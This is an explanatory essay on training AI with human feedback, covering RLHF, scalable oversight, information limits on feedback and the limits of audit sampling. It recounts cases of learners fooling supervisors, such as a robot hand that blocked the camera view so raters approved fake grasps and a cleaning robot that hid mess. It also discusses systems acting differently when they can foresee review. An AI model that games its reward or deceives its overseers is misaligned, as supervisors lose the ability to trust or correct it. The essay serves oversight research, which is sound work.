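# Human feedback as the training signal for learning agents: what it demands of the supervisor, and how the supervisor can be overwhelmed

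## The argument and the background it needs

Human feedback is used to train a machine-learning system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. People reward, compare or correct its behaviour, and a training algorithm changes the system so that it does more of what they approved. Researchers have applied the method to game-playing programs, robots and, above all, language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude. The learner is the system being trained, and the supervisor is the person whose feedback trains it, or another system standing in for that person.

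Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning. A learner observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The algorithm adjusts the learner's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximize the total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A robot learning to scramble an egg has no such score, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a simple reward formula often produces a robot that does well by the formula without doing what anyone wanted. Human feedback can replace the formula as the source of the reward.

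### Kinds of feedback

Evaluative feedback tells the learner how good a behaviour was. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A person watches the learner play and responds positively when the character jumps over a skull and negatively when it runs into one. A choice between two behaviours is also evaluative feedback, since it ranks the two and gives no hint of a third, better one.

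Corrective feedback shows the learner what it should have done, through a demonstration, a push on a robot arm or an edited answer. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) reviews robotics research in which a robot first copies recorded demonstrations and then attempts the task while a person steps in whenever it errs. The second stage matters because the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator got into. A robot that copies them imperfectly drifts into other situations, where it has nothing to copy.

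One teacher can give both kinds of feedback. *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a scheme in which the teacher is a language model. At each time step the teacher either approves the robot's proposed action or replaces it with another, which the robot carries out. The scheme has no signal for "bad", because a correction already implies disapproval and takes no more effort to produce.

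Methods also differ in when the feedback arrives. In live training, the supervisor watches the learner, and each signal changes its behaviour almost immediately. In one such system, described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5 and the algorithm treated silence as zero. Live training needs a person for as long as the learning lasts, so it is impractical for learners that need thousands of hours of practice. The alternative is to store judgements and let the learner train on them with nobody present. Stored judgements become outdated as the learner's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected new ones throughout training, and found that this improved performance and stopped the learner from exploiting weaknesses in what the earlier judgements had taught it.

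### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The 2017 method popularised what developers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a person comparing two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who spent three to five seconds on an average pair and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, which took between half an hour and five hours. With a chatbot, people compare two conversations or two answers instead.

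The next step is to fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts these judgements. It gives every moment of a clip a score. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the total scores of two clips, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Equal totals give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher one about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, the 2017 version also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

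Finally, the learner practises against the reward model, which scores every attempt in place of a person. Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, and they may repeat the whole cycle several times. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment.

A few hours of human judgement, including the mistakes, therefore shape a great deal of the agent's training. As Casper and colleagues stress, the reward model learns from human approval, with no independent record of what was good. Where the two differ, the agent can earn more reward by doing what people approve of than by doing what is good.

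### The argument

Any kind of feedback affects the learner only through what the supervisor approves, rejects or corrects. One argument holds that this is enough to control the learner only under demanding conditions.

1. *Competence.* The supervisor must be more capable than the learner. A less capable supervisor cannot reliably tell good behaviour from bad, and will reward some of each.
2. *Richness.* The signal must carry enough to steer the learner. It can be rich physically, as when a hand guides a robot arm and conveys direction, speed and force together, or rich in its intelligence, as when a teacher explains an error or rewrites an answer.
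3. *Selectivity.* The supervisor must be able to respond selectively: to reward the behaviours that deserve it and not the others, and to do so in time for the response to attach to the right behaviour.
4. If any of these fails, the learner overwhelms the supervisor. Training continues, but whatever happens to get approved now settles the learner's behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted it.

The first three lines state necessary conditions, which makes the argument strong but vulnerable to counterexamples. One clear case of a supervisor training a more capable learner well would refute the competence requirement as it stands. Whether a case counts depends largely on what "more capable" means. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) requires less of the trainer, who must judge behaviour accurately but need not be expert at the task. Zhang and colleagues compare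 such a trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but is still useful. A defender can claim instead that the supervisor must be the better *judge*, but that is a different and weaker claim.

Richness is similarly ambiguous, since it may be a property of each signal or of all of them together, and several hundred thin signals might convey as much as a few rich ones. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that mastered most of a set of simulated robot and game tasks from comparisons alone, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every signal must be rich. Selectivity doesn't require anyone to judge everything either. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this made the results worse.

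The supervisor's approval determines the learner's behaviour even when training goes well. When the supervisor is overwhelmed, that approval stops tracking the quality of the behaviour.

### Three ways of being overwhelmed

A supervisor cannot keep up when there is too much to judge or it comes too fast. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016), an article about Paul Christiano's work, reports his remark that a good evaluation of a decision that a machine made in one second might take several hours.

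A supervisor is outmatched when it cannot tell good work from bad. Davey gives the example of someone who has not mastered chess but has to give feedback to a chess computer. The person criticises a move and later learns that it was right.

A supervisor is misled when training has made bad work look good. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object but saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards it. They could not tell the difference in the images, so they approved the behavior.

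An outmatched supervisor's errors can fall anywhere. Misleading is worse because training reinforces the behaviour that causes the errors. Among many small variations in behaviour, those that happen to fool the supervisor earn reward and become more common. The learner need not intend to deceive, and this can happen even to a supervisor far more capable than the learner, as it did to the people watching the robot hand, who knew what grasping is.

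Some supervisors who seem outmatched would turn out to be merely outpaced if they had enough time. In Davey's article, an amateur chess player cannot make sense of a stronger player's move in a few minutes but can make some progress in a few hours. Pace may also become a problem before difficulty does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI can produce work beyond expert understanding. They have in mind researchers who sign off AI-written code rather than supervisors who give rewards, but approval without understanding is the danger in both jobs.

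### Earlier statements

Parts of the argument are much older than RLHF. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events shortly before a reward more likely, which is reinforcement learning in outline. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments (one bit each, in the usual measure). His example was a child who would feel "very sore indeed" by the time he had discovered the text of "Casabianca", a recitation poem, through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow.

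Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and the orders would then convey what it had to learn, so it would need far fewer rewards. Turing had thus identified the richness requirement and proposed a way to meet it. He also observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He presented this without alarm, as a feature of learning machines.

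Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human slowness may nullify human control of machines. By the time a driver has seen the danger and reacted, the car may already have hit the wall. In his view, understanding a machine is not enough if the understanding comes after the machine has finished. He added that the power to intervene is of little use to someone who lacks the information to use it, and compared such a person to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no sensation of their position. He knew of draughts programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He also recalled that a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master must often have dominated him instead of obeying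 him.

Wiener discusses speed, information and relative intelligence in those four pages, and he comes nearer than other early writers to the whole argument, but he does not quite make it. He worried about the information that flows *to* the supervisor, whereas richness concerns what the supervisor sends back. His main concern was also the control of machines already at work, such as a factory that fills a warehouse with unsaleable bottles before its owner notices. Later texts also combine some of the parts. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives speed and complexity as reasons why people cannot monitor every action of an AI, but has no counterpart to the richness requirement. The full argument is better treated as a combination of old worries than as any one person's thesis.

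### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Researchers now discuss much of this under the name "scalable oversight", which has two meanings. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it for a shortage of supervision. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting its work in detail for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can pass those by hiding the mess. The problem is how best to use limited oversight, for instance by combining rare thorough inspections with frequent quick checks, or by using a reward model.

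*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills the task requires. It cites the 2016 paper for the idea but moves the difficulty from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's ability. A larger budget directly helps a supervisor who lacks time, but it helps one who lacks ability only to the extent that extra hours improve their understanding. Many authors combine the two difficulties. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023), for example, lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as two sources of a single problem. A method that helps with one may do nothing for the other, so it matters which of them an experiment has addressed.

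### Which evidence bears on which requirement

To test competence, researchers need a task on which somebody knows the right answer but the supervisor does not. Bowman and colleagues describe a design like this, called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable at the task than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts supervise the model, and experts check the result only at the end. Researchers can also use a weaker model as the supervisor and measure how well a stronger one learns from it.

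One can partly assess how rich a feedback signal is by calculating the most information it could carry. Experiments can add to this by comparing different forms of feedback on the same task. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), for example, robots learned more from corrections than from evaluations alone.

Testing selectivity means observing the supervisor. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which online workers trained a simulated dog whose early behaviour was bad, middling or good. The workers responded differently to the same later action depending on that early behaviour. Even a perfectly selective supervisor needs some successful behaviour to select. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) calculates that if a learner succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 1,000 trials pass before the supervisor can give feedback that distinguishes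 one behaviour from another.

Testing the fourth line of the argument, that approval rather than quality drives learning once a requirement fails, requires training that runs long enough for the two to diverge. Some experiments achieve this on a small scale, and systems in everyday use do so on a large scale. But nobody controls the conditions in everyday use, so it is easier to tell that approval and quality diverged there than to tell which requirement failed.

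## How much information feedback carries, and how much must be judged

A supervisor's feedback can steer a learner only if it carries enough information, and there are some mathematical limits on how much is enough. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, found the best-known limit, which he called the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable possibilities.

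### Ashby's law

Ashby derived the law from a game between two players, a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance makes a move, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table that both players know determines the outcome. The regulator's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather. Ashby added the restriction that a given response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. The table below follows this rule, with 12 disturbances across the top, three responses down the side and letters for the outcomes.

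| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | **a** | c | b | **d** | f | e | **g** | i | h | **j** | l | k |
| Response 2 | b | **a** | c | e | **d** | f | h | **g** | i | k | **j** | l |
| Response 3 | c | b | **a** | f | e | **d** | i | h | **g** | l | k | **j** |

Each letter appears at most once in a row, so with three rows, a single outcome can cover at most three disturbances. Twelve disturbances therefore lead to at least four different outcomes. The bold letters show a way of playing that achieves four. Reducing the number to three would require a fourth response.

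In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby preferred to take logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \geq V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}$$

In the example, 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which is four outcomes.

This can be applied to training by treating the learner's possible behaviours as the disturbances, the supervisor's signals as the responses and the resulting behaviour as the outcome. If a learner has 1,000 kinds of behaviour, a supervisor who can only approve or disapprove would then leave at least 500 kinds of result. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) concludes more generally that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. If that were right, something close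 to the competence requirement would follow from a theorem.

### Whether the law requires a supervisor to match the learner

It doesn't follow, because the restriction on the table rarely holds in supervision. The same response often works for many situations, a case Ashby himself worked out. Suppose each response can produce the same outcome for up to four disturbances. Three responses can then cover 3 × 4 = 12 disturbances with a single outcome, whereas under the restriction the minimum is four outcomes. Heylighen and Joslyn make the same point in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, where they reject the popular version in which the controller's variety must equal or exceed that of the disturbances. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a fairly complex environment.

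A supervisor also rarely cares about every difference between outcomes. In Ashby's account of regulation, an organism has to keep certain variables within an acceptable range, and any value in that range will do. An editor who rejects every article with an invented quotation uses one response for an unlimited variety of articles. The supervisor has to regulate only whether outcomes are acceptable, and that distinction may be far simpler than the learner. But Ashby's law gives only the minimum variety of responses a supervisor needs. If the writer can't tell from a bare rejection what was wrong, the editor has to give a more detailed response.

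Feedback can also accumulate. Ashby describes the children's game in which a blindfolded player hunts for an object while another calls out "warmer" or "colder", and the hunter always finds it eventually. With well-chosen yes-or-no questions, the search can be fast. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10<sup>73</sup> in the visible universe. Testing the atoms one by one, at a million a second, would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page. If the searcher instead asked which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on at one question a second, the search would take just over four minutes.

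Asking about groups is faster only if the possibilities can be grouped usefully. Ashby gives the example of a machine with 50 inputs that each take 25 values, which gives about 10<sup>70</sup> settings. If each input affects a separate part of the machine, someone can set the inputs one at a time in at most 1,250 trials. This doesn't work if every part affects every other. A supervisor who approves or rejects whole behaviours is closer to testing atoms individually, unless the learner can work out from each verdict what else the supervisor would approve.

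In his last two chapters, Ashby also replies that regulation can be amplified. He considers a water bath that needs either heating or cooling 100 times a day, which takes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. A person could make all of them. But if building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the person can make those instead and get 36 times as much regulation from them in a year. Similarly, 20 mechanics who could never adjust the temperature of 2,000 rooms by hand may be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners. A reward model amplifies a supervisor's regulation by turning a few thousand judgements into millions of scores.

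Ashby deliberately called this supplementation. A crane driver can lift a locomotive because the crane has its own power source, and the mechanics succeed because each air conditioner senses its room's temperature directly. A reward model likewise needs another source of information about cases nobody judged. Amplification also applies to the supervisor's mistakes, since a wrongly built thermostat would make 36,500 wrong corrections.

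Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook good controller designs as a result. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. The web notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* is more admiring and describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. These views are compatible, because a theorem holds wherever its conditions hold, and Dewhurst warns against assuming the conditions without checking. Those conditions mostly fail for a supervisor, so the law does not prove that the supervisor must match the learner.

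Ashby's law rules out control by a supervisor who responds to everything in the same way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a controller *can* do, its intrinsic variety, from what it *will* do, its effective variety, and applies the law to the latter. A rater who gives everything a four on a five-point scale has an intrinsic variety of five but an effective variety of one. The rater lacks selectivity, which a longer scale would not fix.

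Enough variety does not guarantee control. In Ashby's game, the regulator sees every disturbance and knows what outcome each response will produce, so the game leaves out misjudgment. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which applies control theory to military organisation, adds that a controller's responses must also operate at the right scale. A thousand reviewers who each check one answer may all miss a slight political slant that is visible only across all thousand answers.

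### Bits per judgement

Ashby also stated his law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator can't regulate more than it can transmit. That makes it useful to measure feedback in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

A verdict of good or bad, or a choice between two outputs, carries at most 1 bit, and a five-point rating carries at most 2.3. A ranking of *k* items is one of *k*! possible orders (*k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), so it carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(*k*!) bits, which is 4.6 for four items and 18.5 for nine. A ranking of nine items orders all 36 pairs but carries about half as much information as 36 independent comparisons, because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the result for A and C is already known.

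Corrections can carry much more, because they select one alternative from many. To change one word of a 100-word answer, the supervisor chooses a position, which carries up to 6.6 bits, and a new word, which carries up to 13.3 bits with a vocabulary of 10,000. A push on a robot arm selects one direction and force from a continuous range. In one of his exercises, Ashby puts printed English at about 10 bits per word, so a 50-word explanation of a mistake could carry around 500 bits, as much as 500 comparisons.

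These are upper limits, and predictable feedback carries much less information. A supervisor who approves 99% of what the learner does supplies only 0.08 bits per verdict on average, because the learner could have guessed nearly every verdict. Feedback that carries many bits may also contain little that matters, since much of the information in an explanation reflects only which of several equally good phrasings the supervisor chose.

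Feedback signals that each carry little information can be enough together. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons that carried about 1 bit each. The comparisons for each task held roughly as much information in total as a page of prose, yet the agents mastered most of the tasks. The requirement that feedback be rich is therefore more plausible for the feedback as a whole than for each signal.

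### Random errors and shared errors

People also make mistakes, which reduce the information further. Ashby explains the calculation with an example from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A telegraph line carries a stream of zeros and ones and gets 1% of them wrong. This loses 0.081 bits per symbol, which leaves 0.919. The loss is larger than 1% because the recipient doesn't know which symbols are wrong. The error rate is therefore a poor measure of lost information. If someone cut the line and the recipient tossed a coin for each symbol, half of the symbols would still be right, but no information would have arrived.

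For a judge who gives the wrong verdict at random with probability *p*, the most information that each verdict can carry is

$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Error rate | Bits per judgement | Judgements per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.919 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 138 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

When a judge's error rate is near 50%, the information in each judgement is roughly proportional to the square of the judge's advantage over chance. A judge who errs 45% of the time has an advantage of five percentage points, and one with half that advantage has to make about four times as many judgements to provide each bit of information.

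Reaching these figures takes carefully planned questions. Putting the same question to several people and going with the majority is simpler but less efficient. If nine people each err 30% of the time, their majority still errs about 10% of the time, and each bit takes 17 judgements instead of 8. Shannon nevertheless proved that messages sent over an unreliable channel can be as reliable as anyone likes. Ashby notes that this requires either extra capacity or delay, because enough symbols have to accumulate for the errors to average out.

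This considerably weakens the competence requirement. If the errors are random, a supervisor who is right only 55% of the time can compensate by making a very large number of judgements. The main difficulty is then making enough of them, and the supervisor may be unable to keep up.

Adding more judges does not remove errors that the judges share. Suppose that on 90% of questions each judge errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. On the remaining 10%, the bad answer looks better, and each judge has an 80% chance of choosing it. A single judge is wrong on 17% of all questions, and the majority of nine judges is wrong on just under 10%. But on the misleading questions, voting raises the error rate from 80% to 98%. With a thousand judges, the overall error rate would still be 10%, and about 800 of them would back each mistake. Training also rewards the learner for answers that fool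 the judges, so misleading questions could make up far more than 10% of the total by the end.

Shannon's distinction between noise and distortion explains when a shared error can be repaired. A distortion always produces the same output from the same input, so anyone who knows the pattern can reverse it, provided different inputs produce different outputs. For example, a judge who always picks the worse of two answers is as informative as one who always picks the better, once somebody notices. But the people who watched the simulated robot hand approved both real grasps and ones that only looked real, so no number of their verdicts could distinguish the two. A second camera angle would have helped more than additional judges with the same view.

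### Bits per training episode

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can often check the answer. The model may write thousands of words in an episode (one complete attempt) and receive a single score at the end.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab considered how much a model can learn from such scores. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026), they argued that reinforcement learning supplies only a few bits per episode, so a small set of added parameters has enough room to store everything the model learns. Earlier measurements found that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the information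 from a million episodes that each supply 1 bit would fit into fewer than 300,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) states that when a model makes *k* attempts at a problem, the useful information is at most *k* times the entropy of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With a reward of right or wrong, that is at most *k* bits. Sixteen attempts can supply 16 bits if about half succeed, but only 1.3 bits on average if 1% succeed, and none if the model always fails. The attempts contain a great deal of text, but most of it is noise for learning. A model that copies written solutions must also absorb many bits of irrelevant detail, while reinforcement learning keeps the useful signal separate.

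Some experimental evidence supports this indirectly. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a report that LoRA performed about as well as training the full model in reinforcement learning, even when it added as few parameters as possible. That result measures the trained models' performance, not how many bits they absorbed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* also leaves open whether reinforcement learning adds information to a model or mainly changes how often the model does things it could already do.

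If feedback mainly selects among abilities the learner already has, it needs to carry only enough information to make that selection. Turing's child machine needed richer feedback because it had to learn nearly everything from its teacher. Errors are also more dangerous when feedback mainly selects, because a few misleading bits could be enough to select the wrong behaviour.

### Judging a few decisions out of many

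The selectivity requirement is hard to meet if someone has to judge everything the learner does. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed studying an alternative called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but researchers evaluate it on all of them. The learner can use the other episodes to learn how its environment works, and it can learn to predict the reward it would have received. The office-cleaning robot in their example might discover that visible dirt usually goes with a bad rating, and then avoid dirt even when nobody is rating its work.

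Paul Christiano has proposed a version for systems already in use. Each time the system needs human feedback, there is a small chance, 0.001% in his example, that it consults a person, who can take hours or days to answer. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. The system must not be able to foresee when it will consult someone, or it could behave differently in those cases. In a million decisions it would consult someone about ten times, which is few enough for a careful review of each.

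If the predictor is good, the system will fail only in ways that the person would have allowed too. The predictor can't learn much from ten reviews, but Christiano expects a sophisticated system to draw on other knowledge. For example, anyone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the person would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without ever having seen boxes dropped. A weaker system would have to consult people far more often, although many similar systems could share the answers.

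How often is enough depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and fails in one of every 10,000, which gives 100 failures, and a supervisor checks 1% of the decisions at random. Each failure has a 99% chance of going unchecked, so the chance that the supervisor sees at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The supervisor thus has a 37% chance of checking 10,000 decisions and finding no failures. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, three times the actual rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the supervisor must check about 30,000 decisions, or 3% of the total. If the supervisor fails to recognise 30% of the failures in the original sample, the chance of catching any falls from 63% to about 50%.

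On average, the 1% sample contains only one of the 100 failures. To correct the other 99, the learner or the reward model must recognise them as the same kind of mistake. If all 100 mistakes are different, one example will do little. Random checks are even worse at catching a disaster that happens once, because a single bad decision among a million has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. Even if it is sampled, the damage may be done before the supervisor judges it.

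### Quantity, quality and delay

Ten thousand checks take about 11 hours at four seconds each. At three hours each, they would take 15 people a full year. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that such demands on reviewers' time deserve more attention than they get. He thinks the usual picture of a powerful AI whose actions no human could ever understand is less central than the case of an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people could understand given enough time to investigate. When an AI writes new code for a large program, for example, a reviewer has to rate the work and also decide whether it has introduced a security flaw. A few hours might be enough to review one change, but that is too long to spend on each change when there are thousands.

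In such cases the supervisor has a budget for each action, which determines how subtle a problem the supervisor can detect. Shlegeris therefore sees the purpose of oversight methods as giving better judgements at the same cost, or equally good ones at a lower cost. He accepts that if an action is so subtle that judging it would use up an AI project's whole budget, it makes no practical difference whether judging it is impossible or merely unaffordable.

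He also separates low throughput, where the supervisor cannot produce enough judgements, from high latency, where the judgements come too late. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but doesn't make each review faster. Delay harms live training, and an agent that needs approval before a risky action has to sit idle until the approval comes.

Shlegeris asks whether future developers should buy fewer and much more expensive judgements than today, which would make sense if larger models can learn more from each one. Counting bits suggests that quick judgements usually carry more information in total, as long as their errors are random. In 1,000 hours, people could make 900,000 judgements of four seconds each, which would carry up to 107,000 bits at a 30% error rate. If they instead spent an hour on each judgement and erred only 1% of the time, their judgements would carry up to 919 bits. The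 quick judgements would carry less than that only if their error rate were within about two percentage points of 50%.

That comparison assumes that the learner can use every bit, and it doesn't hold when quick judges make the same errors. If a certain kind of bad answer looks good to someone who studies it for four seconds but bad to someone who studies it for an hour, 900,000 quick judgements will teach the learner to produce it. A few dozen slow judgements of a random sample of the same answers could expose the mistake.

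## Whether a supervisor can judge work it could not do

Slow, careful judgements expose a mistake only if the judge can recognise it, but people often judge work they could not do themselves, as diners do in restaurants. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where that is true, a supervisor can train a learner to do things the supervisor can't, so the competence requirement is wrong as stated.

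### Checking and doing

Factoring is the standard example of work that is easier to check than to do. To find the prime factors of 8,051, one can divide it by each prime in turn until reaching the 23rd, 83, which divides it evenly. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. RSA-2048, a challenge number for codebreakers, has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. No known method could find them on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but a laptop could check a proposed pair almost instantly.

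The supervisor's judgement only has to be good enough for the task. It doesn't have to be better than the learner's, and here it isn't, since the learner can multiply just as well.

Leike and colleagues support their assumption with an analogy from computer science. A computation is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. One candidate is the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a route, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it and counting the points.

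The analogy covers only answers that come with something to check. If a learner claims that no such round trip exists, it has no route to show, and nobody knows a general way to prove the claim briefly. Leike and colleagues accept a related exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. But they argue that the supervisor can ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

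How much the supervisor must know also depends on the kind of feedback. A supervisor who demonstrates a task or corrects individual actions has to know roughly what the best behaviour is, and Leike and colleagues note that learners trained this way seldom go far beyond human performance. If the supervisor rates only the outcome, the learner has to work out which of its actions were responsible for it. The competence and richness requirements conflict, because a correction carries more information than a rating but requires the supervisor to know more.

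Some outcomes are too hard for an unaided person to evaluate. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, which is too technical for most people, and corporate networks, which are too complex. Length alone can make evaluation hard, since anyone rating a novel has to read it. When the consequences are delayed, as with a new gene released into an ecosystem, a supervisor who waits for them may judge well but too late to prevent the damage. Judging the plan in advance means predicting its effects, which takes much the same knowledge as making a good plan.

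Other work has no agreed standard. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a novel is good, and no check like multiplication can settle it. A supervisor can still train a learner to write novels to their taste, but nobody can establish that the supervisor's judgements were correct.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, a supervisor should be able to check work it could not produce, because every step of a proof can be inspected. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

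International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that experts need months or even years to review a major result. Even at one month per family, a single reviewer would need 31 years. Checking these proofs by hand may take far more labour than producing them did. It may still take less insight, which is another sense in which Leike and colleagues say evaluation could be easier.

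Machines can do part of the checking. OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right may mean something else. If a definition accidentally describes an object that cannot exist, every claim about that object is true, and Lean will accept a proof of a useless theorem. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so with Lean the supervisor has less to check.

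The other results depend on human review, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may contain errors. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

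Bad writing can overwhelm even a supervisor who knows the subject well. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not make sense of the manuscript. A clearer version might have let him judge it.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed giving the supervisor trained assistants, in a scheme called recursive reward modelling. People first train a model on tasks they can evaluate alone. That model then helps them evaluate a second, more capable model, which helps them evaluate a third, and so on. To train a model that writes novels, the supervisor could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can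 train the assistants in the same way.

The supervisor does less of the evaluation at each stage, so the scheme depends increasingly on the assistants, which must check everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the plot is original, the next model may copy one from another book. Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams.

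They leave open whether mistakes accumulate. If each stage had a 95% chance of preserving sound judgement from the one before, ten stages would preserve it only about 60% of the time. Assistants that look for earlier mistakes could improve those odds, but only if they noticed mistakes that previous assistants had missed.

### Debate

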